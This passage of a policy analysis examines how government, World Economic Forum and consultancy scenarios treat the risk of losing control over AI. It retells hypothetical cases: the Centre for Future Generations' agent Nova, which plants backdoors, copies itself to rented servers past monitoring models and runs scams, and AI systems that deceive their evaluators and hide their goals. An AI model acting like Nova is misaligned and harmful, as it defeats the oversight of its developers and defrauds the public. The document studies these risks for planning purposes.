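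In the annex, the Government Office for Science says that there are currently no known methods for making models reliably follow their operators' intentions, and that human-level capabilities will probably arrive before robust solutions do. Two of the five scenarios nevertheless have AI that matches an average person at most cognitive tasks and generally acts as intended. In Augmented Growth, this follows a burst of safety work and international standards prompted by dangerous incidents. In Transformation Economy, the only explanation is "technical research". Both scenarios are possible, and scenarios don't have to be likely, but only Augmented Growth gives a policymaker much idea of what would have to happen first.

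### Futures without British policy

Both sets of scenarios deliberately exclude any new intervention by the British government. This scope condition is clearly stated, and it is sensible because officials are meant to try out their own policies on the scenarios, which would be awkward if the scenarios already contained some.

The exclusion affects what the scenarios can show about control. Take-Off describes what might happen if Britain does nothing new, so it is not a government forecast. The Government Office for Science left largely benign scenarios out of the first set because most of the experts it consulted thought that only policy could bring one about. In 2026 it added Augmented Growth to balance risks with opportunities. The proportion of scenarios in which control fails reflects these choices, so it does not measure how likely control is to fail.

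Augmented Growth also seems to include some British policy, although the scenarios are meant to leave it out. It gets the highest Security score in the set partly because allies, including the EU and the Five Eyes countries, have agreed on shared safety standards. The UK is one of the Five Eyes, so it presumably helped to make that agreement.

Because the scenarios leave out policy, their users have to add control themselves. The Government Office for Science suggests three exercises: working backwards from a preferred future, testing a policy against each scenario, and testing plans against shocks. One of its sample shocks concerns control, or something close to it. Government and the leading laboratories have agreed checks and guardrails and expect them to work, but the guardrails fail because nobody can evaluate a general intelligence across all its applications. A ministry could use that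 shock to plan for a loss of control, but it could also complete the whole exercise using only the scenarios' figures for jobs and growth.

### How a health department adapted the axis

The 2026 document includes a short case study by the Department of Health and Social Care, which adapted the Office's scenarios for its own planning. The department took highly capable AI as given because it saw the question for the health service as how Britain deploys, governs and captures value from the technology. It then reinterpreted the remaining axes, turning security into the question of "whether governance frameworks can manage risk without constraining competitiveness".

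The original axis is about whether AI systems stay within human control or evade it, which the wording of a regulation can't settle. The department's version is instead about how strictly officials choose to regulate, and the worry is that they might be too strict. An obedient AI industry would sit at different points on the department's axis depending on how heavily it was regulated, and it isn't clear where a system that deceives its regulators would go.

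The department kept three scenarios: Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. To its credit, these include the one in which AI hides its goals. It examined all three for readiness, value, sovereignty and competitive position, and then looked at the health and care systems, patients, staff and equity. Nothing in this list requires an analyst to consider loss of control, though one could raise it under "readiness" by asking whether a hospital could still prescribe drugs and schedule operations after switching off an AI system it no longer trusted.

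The published account is only a few paragraphs long and doesn't describe the finished scenarios, so the department may have dealt with misaligned AI in them and can't fairly be said to assume control. But the case shows how the assumption that AI stays controllable can enter when one body adapts another's scenarios. The Office built an axis that includes control, and the department, which had an ordinary interest in hospitals and competitiveness, redefined it. The Office encourages such adaptation and published this one as a model for others.

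### Control outside the axes

*The future of AI*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, develops five scenarios with two endings each. It builds them from two main axes and a longer list of factors behind those axes. The first axis is whether AI research automates itself and speeds up or progress levels off, and the second is whether one actor dominates AI or several compete. Neither axis covers whether AI stays controllable, so judged by them alone, the set assumes that it does. However, its stories include some of the most detailed failures of control in the foresight literature discussed here.

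The difference comes from the assumptions that the Centre lists at the start of each scenario, so readers can see where the premise of control changes. In Diplomacy, the Centre assumes that developers struggle to keep AI aligned and that systems learn to deceive them. In Take-off (the Centre's scenario, separate from the British one), competition pushes safety work aside. In Big AI, AI agents carry out objectives that people set and still need human oversight. When attackers plant hidden instructions on websites to mislead these agents, companies use smaller models to monitor the larger ones, which works well enough.

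Diplomacy follows an AI agent called Nova. While helping its developer's engineers with cybersecurity, Nova plants backdoors in the company's systems. They stay unused for months because the instance that planted them has been shut off and each new session starts without memory of earlier ones. After Nova's public release, a user keeps telling it to make fast money from cryptocurrency. Nova rediscovers one of the backdoors, copies itself to rented servers in several countries and begins running scams. The company's monitoring models fail to detect this. Researchers at an outside non-profit eventually notice Nova's writing style in several scam campaigns, and the company shuts the copies down with help from US Cyber Command and the major cloud providers. By then, Nova has made about $140,000.

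The fraud is financially trivial, but its political effects change the rest of the scenario. Senior people resign, the American president calls for a pause in deploying new AI, and governments fund alignment research. Later, the United States and China both stop their companies from releasing more capable models to the public. Nova is a small failure that people correct, but it would still ruin a forecast of AI adoption made the year before, which is a problem for the weak form of the control assumption. The political reaction is the Centre's guess, and governments might just as easily ignore a fraud of that size.

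The two endings of Diplomacy then differ in whether anyone solves the technical problem. In one, researchers develop a reliable "lie detector" for AI and use older, aligned models to check newer ones, after which an international licensing system allows rapid growth. In the other, models stop reasoning in text that people can read, outside researchers can't get access to the most advanced systems, and rivalry between the United States and China weakens the restrictions. This is close to a control axis, applied after the story has started. The good ending depends on a fortunate discovery, because a chain of models checking one another has to start with a trustworthy one.

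Take-off, by the Centre for Future Generations, leaves open whether its AI systems have hidden goals, while the British scenario tells readers from the start that its AI does. In Take-off, a few researchers become uneasy in 2027 because their AI systems behave too perfectly. They suspect that the systems have learned to give evaluators what they want. The available lie detectors can't settle the matter because they use older models as a standard, and those may already have learned to deceive. Executives dismiss the concern. The scenario can then end in a "cognitive revolution" with enormous prosperity, or in loss of control, where the systems had only pretended to serve people. Both endings follow from the same events, so a policymaker who reads as far as 2027 has the same evidence as the characters and can't tell which future is coming. The British approach makes the danger easier to understand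 but removes the uncertainty that officials would face.

Control is a smaller part of the Centre's Arms race scenario. Safety becomes a lower priority, and neither great power has a plan for AI that rapidly improves itself, but no AI system pursues its own goals in either ending. In the ending where war breaks out, commanders hand over decisions because people are too slow, and retaliation begins within seconds with minimal human oversight. The weapons do roughly what the two militaries built them to do, so the scenario involves passive loss of control but almost no misalignment.

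The axes alone would therefore give a reader the wrong idea about some of these exercises:

| Exercise | What it varies | Treatment of control |
|---|---|---|
| Government Office for Science, first set | Capability; ownership, access and constraints; safety; use; geopolitics | An axis, with misuse placed elsewhere |
| Government Office for Science, 2026 set | Capability; distribution and access; security; adoption; labour displacement; global cooperation | An axis, sharing one score with malicious use |
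| Department of Health and Social Care adaptation | Access; security; adoption; global cooperation | The axis now concerns regulation and competitiveness, but Take-Off remains |
| OECD trajectories | Speed of progress in AI capability | Outside the paper's scope |
| Centre for Future Generations | Fast or gradual progress; centralised or decentralised development | No main axis; set by each story's assumptions and endings |

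## AI in the World Economic Forum's risk and jobs reports

A scenario team can leave out the question of whether AI stays controllable through its choice of axes, and a survey team can do so through the answers it offers. The omission is harder to notice in a survey because the results are presented as numbers from hundreds of experts. The World Economic Forum, which brings political and business leaders together in Davos each January, publishes both kinds of study. Its *Global Risks Report* ranks global risks by survey, its *Future of Jobs Report* collects employers' expectations, and in January 2026 it published four scenarios for AI and work.

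### How categories decide what a survey can find

Suppose a hospital asks its staff every year to rate ten dangers, one of which is "problems with equipment". One year the staff are thinking of lifts that keep breaking down, and the next year of a radiotherapy machine that sometimes gives the wrong dose. If the average rating is 5 both times, the director sees no change. Infection is a separate entry, so a nurse worried about badly cleaned instruments could count them under equipment, infection or both. The survey shows how much each heading worries staff, but not which dangers they had in mind.

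The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) uses a much more careful survey, but it has the same difficulty. The survey ran from 12 August to 22 September 2025. The Forum received 1,564 responses and kept 1,302 after removing duplicates and any completed in under two minutes. Of the respondents it kept, 38% came from business, 24% from academia, and most of the rest from government, civil society and international organisations. They rated the "likely impact (severity)" of 33 risks over two years and over ten, on a scale from 1 to 7, and the Forum ranked the risks by average score.

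The list has one entry for AI, "adverse outcomes of AI technologies", which the World Economic Forum defines as "intended or unintended negative consequences of advances in AI and related technological capabilities". The definition includes generative AI and covers harm to people, companies, ecosystems and economies. It is broad enough to include misuse, accidents and loss of control, but it gives no examples. Most of the 33 definitions do, and the one for natural disasters unrelated to weather even lists asteroid strikes. Nothing on the form would suggest AI that resists correction to a respondent who hadn't already thought of it.

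The 2024 edition surveyed more experts than the 2026 edition, almost 1,500 according to the Chartered Institute of Export & International Trade (2024). The 2025 edition surveyed fewer, with over 900 taking part in September and October 2024, as IT-Online reported. The Forum renamed one risk between the 2025 and 2026 editions, but it tries to keep the idea behind each risk broadly the same from year to year.

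| Edition | Respondents | AI's rank over two years | AI's rank over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Almost 1,500 | 29 | 6 |
| 2025 | Over 900 | 31 | 6 |
| 2026 | 1,302 | 30 | 5 |

A change of one or two places in rank from one year to the next means little, because different people answer the survey each year. The jump in rank between the two time horizons is much more interesting, and in 2026 it was the largest for any of the 33 risks.

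Averages can also hide a worried minority. Another question in the 2026 survey asked respondents to pick the one risk most likely to cause a global crisis that year. AI came eighth, with 4% of the votes, or about 50 people, although it ranked only 30th for severity over two years. For example, if ten people in a hundred rated AI 7 and the other ninety rated it 3, its average would be 3.4, below any risk that everybody rated 4. But if those ten people all picked AI as the most likely cause of a crisis, it could easily reach the top ten of a list on which most risks get 1% or 2%. The difference in AI's rank may also be partly because one question was about likelihood and the other about severity.

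### What a respondent might count elsewhere

Many of the harms that people associate with AI could also go under another heading on the Forum's list:

| Harm | Other heading that could cover it |
|---|---|
| AI replaces workers | Lack of economic opportunity or unemployment (the definition names automation) |
| AI produces convincing fake news | Misinformation and disinformation |
| Criminals use AI to break into computers | Cyber insecurity |
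| A government uses AI to watch its citizens | Censorship and surveillance |
| Terrorists use AI to design a pathogen | Biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or hazards |
| An AI error shuts down a power grid | Disruptions to critical infrastructure |
| An AI system resists attempts to shut it down | None, unless it causes one of the harms above |

AI's rank is therefore hard to interpret. Misinformation ranked second over two years and fourth over ten, and cyber insecurity ranked sixth and eighth, so respondents may be worried about AI's near-term effects without giving AI itself a high score. The World Economic Forum likewise takes AI's low two-year rank to mean that respondents see the risk either as fairly distant or as part of more current risks, such as armed conflict and misinformation.

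AI's fifth place in the ten-year ranking is hard to interpret because the ranking doesn't show which risks respondents counted under AI. If they consistently count misinformation, hacking and job losses under their own headings, the AI category mostly covers accidents and loss of control, and fifth place would be striking evidence that experts take these seriously. If they count deepfakes and unemployment under AI as well, fifth place is almost no evidence about loss of control. In the 2024 edition, the World Economic Forum thought that AI's high ten-year rank probably reflected the "possible systemic or even existential nature" of the risks, which may be right but can't be confirmed from the ranking.

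The same problem affects the questions about consequences. The Forum gives each respondent ten risks chosen at random and asks which others each would trigger. The answers must come from the same list of 33, so a respondent can link AI to misinformation but not to loss of control. Misinformation and cyber insecurity are among the risks most closely associated with AI, and the Forum recommends public awareness and education partly because they would reduce these two. Education may well help people recognise a deepfake, but it would be much less useful to an engineer who can't switch off an AI system.

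Respondents could nominate a risk they thought was missing, but the rankings cover only the 33 risks on the list. The Forum has good reasons not to split the AI entry into four. The questionnaire is already long, comparisons with earlier years would become harder, and AI would take up several places in the rankings. Still, the Forum does split some subjects more finely. Its separate survey of over 11,000 business leaders lists cyber insecurity and cyber warfare as different risks.

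An easier solution would be to add a follow-up question. The Forum already asks survey respondents who gave a risk a 6 or 7 over ten years which approaches would do most to reduce it. It could also ask them whether they were thinking mainly of misuse, accidents, lost jobs or loss of control.

### Loss of control in the text of the risk reports

The Forum can write about a danger that its survey doesn't isolate, and how much it has written about AI has varied considerably. The 2024 edition had a chapter called "AI in charge", which the Forum later described as focusing on market concentration, inequality between those who own AI and those who don't, and the use of AI in geopolitical and military conflict. Despite the chapter's title, these are mostly questions about which people control AI, rather than whether anyone does.

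The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2025* (2025) focuses its detailed look at the next ten years on pollution, biotechnology and super-ageing societies. It also warns against complacency about AI, in a passage quoted by The National (2025), citing the field's rapid change and AI's higher place in the ten-year ranking than in the two-year one.

In 2026 the World Economic Forum was far more direct, writing in a chapter called "AI at large" that "the ultimate threat to societies is a loss of control to AI systems". It mainly means passive loss of control, in which human influence over the economy, culture and government shrinks as AI takes over people's work. It cites a paper on "gradual disempowerment" by Jan Kulveit, the critic of AGI economics, and several colleagues. The Forum says this could happen within ten years even if AI improves only in small steps. It adds that the more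 developers use AI agents to build new agents, the more they risk no longer understanding how their own systems work.

This discussion takes up two paragraphs at the end of a passage about unemployment, loneliness and deepfakes. The Forum opens the chapter with three points, on labour markets, people's sense of purpose and military AI, and does not mention the "ultimate threat" in any of them.

Earlier in the same chapter, the Forum considers what might happen to work if AI approached general intelligence. Entire categories of cognitive and creative work could disappear, the owners of capital would collect the gains, and society would divide into people who "control intelligent infrastructure" and people who depend on it. This scenario assumes that people stay firmly in control of the most capable AI in the report. The two passages don't strictly contradict each other, because owners might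 collect the gains for years before losing their influence. But the Forum doesn't connect them, and a reader interested in inequality would probably remember only the passage in which the owners stay in charge.

Most of the recommendations are about reskilling, social protection and monitoring the labour market. The World Economic Forum also calls for international minimum standards on safety, transparency and ethics, particularly for military, biometric and large-scale decision-making systems, and compares the cooperation needed with safeguards for nuclear and biological weapons. Such standards would be a serious policy against loss of control, but the Forum's stated reason for them is that fragmented regulation encourages a race to the bottom. The proposal would make just as much sense without the chapter's two paragraphs on loss of control. The warning in those paragraphs is clear and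 sounds prominent, but very little else in the chapter depends on it.

### The 170 million new jobs

The Forum's *Future of Jobs Report 2025* is based on a survey of how employers expect their businesses and workforces to change by 2030. Its best-known projection is that the world will gain 170 million jobs and lose 92 million, a net increase of 78 million. Of the companies surveyed, 86% expect AI to transform their business.

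The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) attributes the 170 million and the 92 million to several global trends together, including geoeconomic fragmentation, technological change and the green transition. A week later, the Forum repeated both numbers in its risk report, in a passage on AI and automation, as one estimate of the effect on the labour market. Someone who read only the risk report could easily conclude that AI alone would create 170 million jobs.

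In a survey like this, AI is a driver of business change, like an ageing population or rising energy prices. It leads employers to hire some people and dismiss others, and it does whatever work they give it. A hypothetical insurer might reply that it will replace 400 claims handlers with AI agents by 2030 and hire 150 people to run them, a net loss of 250 jobs. If the agents then started hiding their mistakes and the insurer had to switch them off, it would need 400 claims handlers whom it no longer employed. The insurer's answer would not mention this possibility, because it was reporting what it expected to happen.

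This is a sensible way to run an employer survey. Personnel managers know their hiring plans and have no special knowledge of AI alignment. Over five years, if AI systems don't become much more capable than today's, the survey also relies only on the weak form of the control assumption, that failures will be small enough to correct. The totals would be a poor guide to a world in which AI did most of the work, but they aren't meant to describe one.

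### Four Futures for Jobs

The scenarios of January 2026 go much further than the employer survey, since two of the four have AI progressing at an exponential rate. The World Economic Forum developed them with chief strategy officers and other experts, and meant them to help businesses plan for 2030. One axis is AI advancement, which covers the capability and autonomy of AI and can be exponential or incremental. The other is workforce readiness, meaning how widely workers have the skills they need in an economy that runs on AI. No axis covers whether AI does what people want, but the scenarios do describe who supervises it:

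| Scenario | AI progress | Workforce readiness | Who supervises the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supercharged Progress | Exponential | Widespread | Workers oversee hundreds of "digital employees" |
| The Age of Displacement | Exponential | Limited | Some firms hand decisions to agents with little or no oversight |
| Co-Pilot Economy | Incremental | Widespread | People keep the main decision-making roles |
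| Stalled Progress | Incremental | Limited | Many regulators tighten their rules, and firms use AI selectively |

The Forum also compares the scenarios on eight indicators: AI's score on a test of understanding across many subjects, workers' AI literacy, productivity growth, unemployment, consumer confidence, the share of businesses that are scaling up AI agents, the gap between high and low wages, and the profit margins of large American companies. None of them measures whether people can control AI. The closest is the indicator on agents, which counts the firms that use them widely but doesn't measure whether those firms could stop them.

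The Forum included AI literacy even though, as it says in a footnote, nobody has a good global measure of it. It gave "N/A" as the starting value and an arrow for the direction of change in each scenario. Even if control also lacks a good global measure, the Forum could have done the same for the share of firms able to run their business with their AI agents switched off.

The executive survey quoted in the introduction has a similar gap. It gave over 10,000 executives eight statements about what AI will do, none of which covered losing control of it. Among the respondents, 54% expected AI to displace many existing jobs, 45% expected higher profit margins and 12% expected higher wages. The other statements were about new jobs, prices, access to goods, industry concentration and discrimination.

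Control does come up in the stories. In Supercharged Progress, AGI is much closer than people had expected, economic growth approaches double digits, and "looming AGI risks" weigh on the long-term outlook and investor confidence. The World Economic Forum doesn't explain what these risks are, and they might mainly concern jobs. A later table is more specific, listing "weakening control over AI agents, autonomous systems and multiplying proprietary models" among the scenario's top risks. Control weakens because AI is becoming more complex and capable faster than businesses and governments can adapt.

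Nothing in the scenario seems to follow from this. Investment rises rapidly despite investors' worries, profit margins increase, and no agent does anything its owner would object to. The scenario's advice to businesses includes investing in AI governance, but it starts with redesigning business models around "high-autonomy processes", which would presumably weaken control further. Both remarks could be deleted without changing the growth, the profits or the arrows for the eight indicators, which makes this a mention without consequence.

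In the more alarming Age of Displacement scenario, firms are so short of skilled people that some let AI agents make all their decisions, with little or no human oversight. Governments wonder how democratic oversight can work when autonomous systems make key decisions, and talks on common AI safety standards are deadlocked. The companies that own the leading models still find AI extremely profitable and gain "unchecked influence" over the world economy. The scenario's economic instability comes from outages and from political restrictions on computing power and access to AI. It includes no case in which AI that is working properly does something firms don't want.

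### The best case for Four Futures

This reading is arguably too harsh. In The Age of Displacement, the World Economic Forum explains why firms give up oversight, lists the lack of oversight among the top risks, and advises businesses to set up roles and procedures that "ensure oversight and control over critical processes". The Forum would have much less reason to give this advice if the firms in the scenario still had people checking their agents' decisions.

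The workforce axis can also be read as a partial control axis, because skilled workers can supervise AI. The top risks in The Age of Displacement include a shortage of people for "oversight functions". People direct the agents when the workforce is ready, but some agents run unmonitored when it isn't. On this reading, the Forum does vary control but makes it depend on people's skills, which is natural in a paper about jobs.

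This argument is fairly convincing for passive loss of control, but it doesn't work for misalignment. A well-trained supervisor can still miss an AI system's deception, and training more supervisors won't help much if nobody knows how to detect it. The Forum's own scenarios provide some evidence of this, since control over AI agents is weakening even in Supercharged Progress, where the workforce is as ready as in any of them. One worker in that scenario may be responsible for hundreds of agents, which leaves little time to check each one.

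The advice about oversight also appears only under The Age of Displacement. The Forum's nine "no-regret" strategies, meant to help in any scenario, include ethical guardrails and starting with small, controlled experiments, but not keeping the ability to run critical processes without AI. The Forum's shorter article, *Here are four ways AI and talent trends could reshape jobs*, which many people will read instead, keeps the warning about over-reliance and lack of oversight in The Age of Displacement. It drops the AGI risks and the weakening control, the only references to the problem in Supercharged Progress, which is the scenario with the fastest progress and the best-prepared workers.

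The paper partly addresses passive loss of control in one scenario, and it assumes in all four that the AI does what its owners ask. That may be enough for businesses planning for 2030 in the two scenarios with incremental progress. Such limited treatment is harder to justify in a scenario where AGI is approaching and AI has become as central to industry as the electricity grid.

The Forum as an institution is aware of the risk of losing control of AI. Its risk report, published seven days after the jobs scenarios, calls loss of control the "ultimate threat". Some of the same people worked on both, including Mark Elsner, the head of the Forum's Global Risks Initiative, who is listed as a contributor to *Four Futures* and was on the core team for the risk report. The most likely explanation for the difference is that each publication kept to its own subject. A strategy officer who reads only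 the jobs report would not learn how serious a threat the risk report considers loss of control to be.

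## Consultancy scenarios and the commercial interest in manageable AI

The large consultancies write scenarios for much the same readers as the World Economic Forum, and they also sell those readers help with adopting AI. This may give them a reason to present AI as risky but manageable, since it is hard to sell clients a project about a danger they can do nothing about. The consultancies' documents support part of this suspicion but count against the rest.

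### Four sets of scenarios

EY's *Will government shape AI’s future — or will AI shape government?* is written for American officials. PwC's *Value in motion* models the world economy under different uses of AI and different responses to climate change. Deloitte based its four futures of generative AI in the enterprise largely on surveys from 2024. *Beyond Tomorrow*, by Lang, Iny and colleagues (2026) at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), looks furthest ahead and describes four possible worlds in 2050.

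| Set | What varies | Scenario that gets the most from AI | What goes wrong in it | Advice to clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EY, to 2030 | Speed of progress, regulation, market power | Transform | Change outpaces institutions and oversight | Evaluate powerful systems independently, keep fallbacks, make someone accountable |
| PwC, to 2035 | How responsibly firms use AI; climate policy; global cooperation | Trust-Based Transformation | Climate damage and stranded assets, which AI's benefits outweigh | Reinvent business, operating and energy models |
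| Deloitte, to 2027 | Whether AI meets companies' goals; whether people share the gains | All systems go | Relentless change, cyberattacks, agent systems too complex to manage | Train staff, plan the workforce continuously, share the gains |
| Lang and colleagues, to 2050 | Combinations of outcomes in technology, trade, energy and government | AI Abundance | AI-enhanced cyberattacks in the 2030s, then a treaty | Prepare for AI-only rivals, invest in digital trust, help to shape regulation |

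None of the four uses people's control over AI as a main factor, but all of them come near the subject.

In EY's Transform scenario, systems approaching general-purpose reasoning move from laboratories into the daily work of government. EY calls speed the "threat vector" because it strains institutions, oversight and public trust. It recommends independent evaluation and fallbacks, which would leave an agency much better placed if a system stopped obeying it. EY's recommendations therefore address loss of control fairly well, although fallbacks are just as useful in ordinary failures such as power cuts.

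In the AGI scenario of EY's *Unlocking Possibilities*, AI platforms have become "robust, trustworthy and widely accessible" by 2030, although the introduction mentions considerable risks "around AI safety and control". The same passage appears in EY's *The Four Futures of AI*, which is based on that framework and invites clients to sessions at the firm's AI lab. There the phrase reads "AI safety and collapse", presumably because of an editing slip. The slip is an accidental version of the deletion test, since the word "control" disappeared and the passage around it didn't need to change.

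In EY's Collapse scenario, governments lose control to companies. One platform, or a tight oligopoly, owns the models that agencies depend on, and leaving has become expensive. EY recommends interoperability, public alternatives and exit options in contracts. These measures would help against a vendor that raised its prices, but they would help less if the vendor couldn't control its own AI.

Deloitte's two axes are about business results: whether generative AI improves companies' performance, and whether its benefits are shared or unequal. The scenario called "growth with costs" comes closest to a loss of control. In it, AI has taken over software design, coding and customer contact, and the results are "increasingly difficult for humans to understand and manage". Deloitte suggests that people should be "controlling the loop" rather than just being in it, mainly so that errors don't compound.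 The firm says it chose scenarios relevant to enterprises and did not try to cover every kind. That limit is reasonable for a study that looks three years ahead at the chatbots and early agents of 2024.

### How PwC turns responsibility into growth

PwC shows more of its workings than the others, so its treatment of AI failures is easier to follow. The firm first models a single company, which can be responsible, typical or reckless in its use of AI. The inputs include the company's "Responsible AI budget" in dollars, the number of public AI incidents, their severity, and public trust on a scale from 0 to 100. PwC then fills each scenario with a different mix of companies and passes the results to a standard model of world trade, along with two further assumptions:

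| Scenario | Companies' conduct | Productivity gain from adopting AI | New human tasks for every ten automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust-Based Transformation | About two-thirds fully responsible | 33% | 12 |
| Tense Transition | Typical | 17% | 10 |
| Turbulent Times | About two-thirds do only what the law requires | 1% | 8 |

According to PwC's *The leader's guide to value in motion*, AI could add between 1% and 15% to the world economy of 2035, depending on the scenario. Much of that gap comes from the assumptions PwC put in. Its specialists estimated the mix of companies through discussion, without data, and the firm chose a high, middling or low productivity gain to suit each scenario.

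In Turbulent Times, the lack of guardrails leads to disappointment and AI incidents, businesses lose trust in AI, and they reorganise less of their work around it. The economic cost of a failure is therefore mostly that companies gain less from AI. Even the reckless world ends up with a small benefit. This makes responsible practice a way to get more growth out of AI, which is a convenient message for a firm that sells both AI and advice on using it responsibly. (It may also be true, of course.)

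A loss of control could do much more damage than that, but this kind of model would show it poorly. PwC says its trade model assumes smooth adjustment and handles sudden breaks poorly, such as economic crises, geopolitical shocks and climate tipping points. An AI system that thousands of companies relied on and couldn't stop would presumably be another such break. So the method would have kept a severe loss of control out of the growth figures even if everyone at PwC had been very worried about it.

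### BCG's Singularity

AI Abundance is the most prosperous of BCG's four worlds. In this scenario, the global economy more than triples between 2025 and 2050, and people work about 25% fewer hours. During the Compute Wars of 2032 to 2034, AI-enhanced cyberattacks on hospitals, power grids and transport affect more than a billion people. Governments respond in 2035 with a treaty that requires developers to disclose every model with more than 10 trillion parameters and open it to auditing. A new international agency supervises the developers.

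That is a stronger policy on AI than most business scenarios contain, and it could help against loss of control. But it responds to misuse, in the form of attacks that people in the scenario generally blame on states that wanted to slow their rivals.

In Lang and colleagues' scenario for 2050, some firms consist entirely of AI agents, coordinated by a central agent. They advise existing companies to compete with these firms or work alongside them, perhaps as their sales force. They expect people to remain essential for setting agendas and judging ideas, but this leaves open who gives the central agent its instructions in a firm with no human employees.

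Unlike the other three sets, *Beyond Tomorrow* discusses uncontrollable AI separately, in a chapter on "shocks". The chapter lists ten events that could change everything, including a pandemic that infects 90% of humanity, a cure for ageing and the AI Singularity, in which AI exceeds human reasoning and rapidly improves itself without people. Such machines could be very hard to turn off "even if the machines didn't go rogue", and they might see humanity as a threat. Lang and colleagues don't suggest that leaders plan for any of the ten. They say in their first chapter that the scenarios leave out the Singularity, and in an appendix that they excluded "extreme, low-likelihood events that are incompatible with business planning".

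This is a proper scope condition, and readers are unlikely to miss it, but it rests on two very different reasons. The first, that the Singularity is unlikely by 2050, is a claim about AI that evidence could support or undermine. The second, that the Singularity is incompatible with business planning, concerns how useful the scenario is to a client, and it would hold even if the Singularity were quite likely.

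### Governance as something to buy or build

These documents consistently present governance, trust and guardrails as things an organisation can acquire. EY tells agencies to set up standards, auditing and incident response, and to build public registries and appeal procedures before a crisis forces them to. PwC's model includes a budget line for responsible AI. Lang and colleagues recommend investing in a "digital trust architecture" made up of watermarking, records of where data came from, and protection against cyberattacks, so that automated systems are "fail-safe".

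Deloitte goes furthest in a newer set of scenarios, from 2026, about AI agents in the workplace. The scenarios differ in whether companies treat agents as labour or as infrastructure, and whether many or few organisations benefit. Governance and trust are two of the four priorities Deloitte recommends in every scenario. It advises companies to map the work their agents do, decide where a person must be accountable, and build checkpoints that are difficult to bypass. It warns that oversight could become a rubber stamp once managers judge it by how fast people approve things, and that mistakes could spread quickly where few people are watching. These warnings describe fairly well how passive loss of control might start in an office.

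Much of this advice is sensible, but the items on the list differ in how much they could do about AI that works against its owner. A watermark helps show where a picture came from, but it doesn't stop anything. An accountability rule identifies the manager who has to answer for an agent, but that manager may be unable to switch it off without stopping the business. Independent testing and a rehearsed fallback are far more useful, but a client who asks only for "governance" may get the weaker measures instead. All these measures also work best if AI systems are basically correctable. An audit trail, for example, is good evidence of what an agent did unless the agent can tamper with it.

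### The incentive argument

The suspicion about consultancies can be written as an argument with three premises:

1. The firms earn money from helping clients to adopt AI.
2. Their scenarios help to sell that work.
3. A risk that no client can manage sells nothing.

Conclusion: the firms leave such risks out of their scenarios.

The first premise is plainly true, although the size of the commercial interest is harder to establish. Trade Magazin's article on the launch of the PwC scenarios, *PwC Value in Motion*, also covers PwC's Agent OS, a system that is supposed to get AI agents into a company's operations up to ten times faster than traditional methods. Deloitte's *Turn AI adoption into AI advantage* comes from an alliance with Google Cloud and discusses Google's Gemini Enterprise platform. Deloitte has also expanded an alliance with the chipmaker NVIDIA. According to one secondary summary,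 *Deloitte’s Generative AI Position*, the firm has committed $3 billion to generative and agentic AI through 2030, against annual revenue of $70.5 billion. The $3 billion is spending rather than income, and it needs checking against Deloitte's own accounts.

These products and alliances show that the firms have a stake in AI, but not what share of their income depends on it. That share matters because a consultancy that earned 40% of its fees from AI would have more to lose by frightening its clients about it than one that earned 2%.

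The evidence for the second premise is where the firms put their scenarios. EY offers its four futures as sessions with its own experts, and it promotes a programme for redesigning companies around AI agents on the same page as the scenarios. PwC's *Envisioning three tomorrows* (2025) tells readers that imagining their company in three futures "will help you locate opportunity", and links to the firm's AI services. When PwC announced the research, its chief commercial officer talked about helping clients to create value and build trust. The scenarios therefore look at least partly like marketing, but this evidence doesn't show that they bring in work or that anyone changed a scenario to make it sell better.

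The firms also publish futures that are bad for AI sales. In Deloitte's "bubble bursts" scenario, AI keeps making subtle errors, companies that cut staff too early regret it, and the technology industry slumps. Elsewhere Deloitte advises clients to adopt a "less is more" mindset and not to push for the widest possible use. In EY's Constraint scenario, public outcry and strict regulation follow a series of AI failures. Every gloomy scenario still comes with something for the client to do, so if commercial interest shapes these sets, it does so more subtly than by making them cheerful.

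### Whether an unmanageable risk sells nothing

BCG comes close to stating the third premise in a 2026 article for chief executives. It defines AGI as AI with "virtuoso-level" ability across the full range of human capabilities, and says that no amount of planning or investment can prepare a chief executive for it. It therefore advises companies to prepare for AI that keeps improving but still has uneven strengths and weaknesses.

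The article presents this as a version of Pascal's wager. Every plan is equally useless if AGI arrives, but companies that planned for limited AI do well if it doesn't, so planning for limited AI is the better choice however likely AGI is. Unlike Pascal, who used his wager to argue for taking an extreme possibility seriously, BCG uses it to set one aside. The logic is sound if plans make no difference in the extreme case and the choice of plan doesn't affect whether that case happens. Both conditions are roughly true for the head of a furniture company.

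They are much less right for a government. BCG's article describes the American government restricting access to new models, and more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies calling for help to build tools that could slow AI development. Public decisions can evidently affect which kind of AI arrives and who gets to use it. *AI National Security Scenarios*, a report on a workshop held by the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, gives the opposite advice to BCG's, saying that governments must prepare for a full range of scenarios, including AGI or superintelligence within five years.

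The AGI in BCG's article doesn't escape control, either. It does what companies want so well that knowledge work becomes obsolete and nobody has an advantage left. The article shows that a consultancy can set aside an extreme outcome because clients can't prepare for it, but it isn't evidence that any firm has set aside loss of control for that reason.

The obvious objection to the third premise is that a consultancy could also make good money by frightening clients a little and then helping them feel safe. In a survey that Deloitte cites, nearly 70% of respondents called "an inability to trust and govern agents" a major barrier to getting value from them. That worry is an obstacle for a firm that advises on agents, but it also gives clients a reason to seek its advice. EY lists its Responsible AI work next to its four futures.

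Defenders of the argument can fairly reply that this only works for risks with a remedy, but many losses of control would have one. In the Centre for Future Generations scenario about the AI agent Nova, for example, people shut down the escaped copies. Consultants could easily sell preparations for something like that, such as a drill in which a bank switches off its agents for a day, or a check on whether an insurer still employs anyone who can handle claims by hand. A firm that thought only of its fees might well include a small, alarming loss of control in its scenarios. So commercial interest may help to explain why the worst outcomes are missing, but it only weakly explains why moderate ones are.

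### Other reasons for the omission

Companies want advice about decisions they can make. The chief executive of a supermarket chain can choose how many AI agents to use and which staff to train, but can't decide how a laboratory trains its next model. Scenarios written to help with the first kind of decision will naturally contain little about the second. This justifies the omission better for Deloitte and PwC than for EY's government scenarios, because officials can write testing rules, pay for research and decide what public services may depend on.

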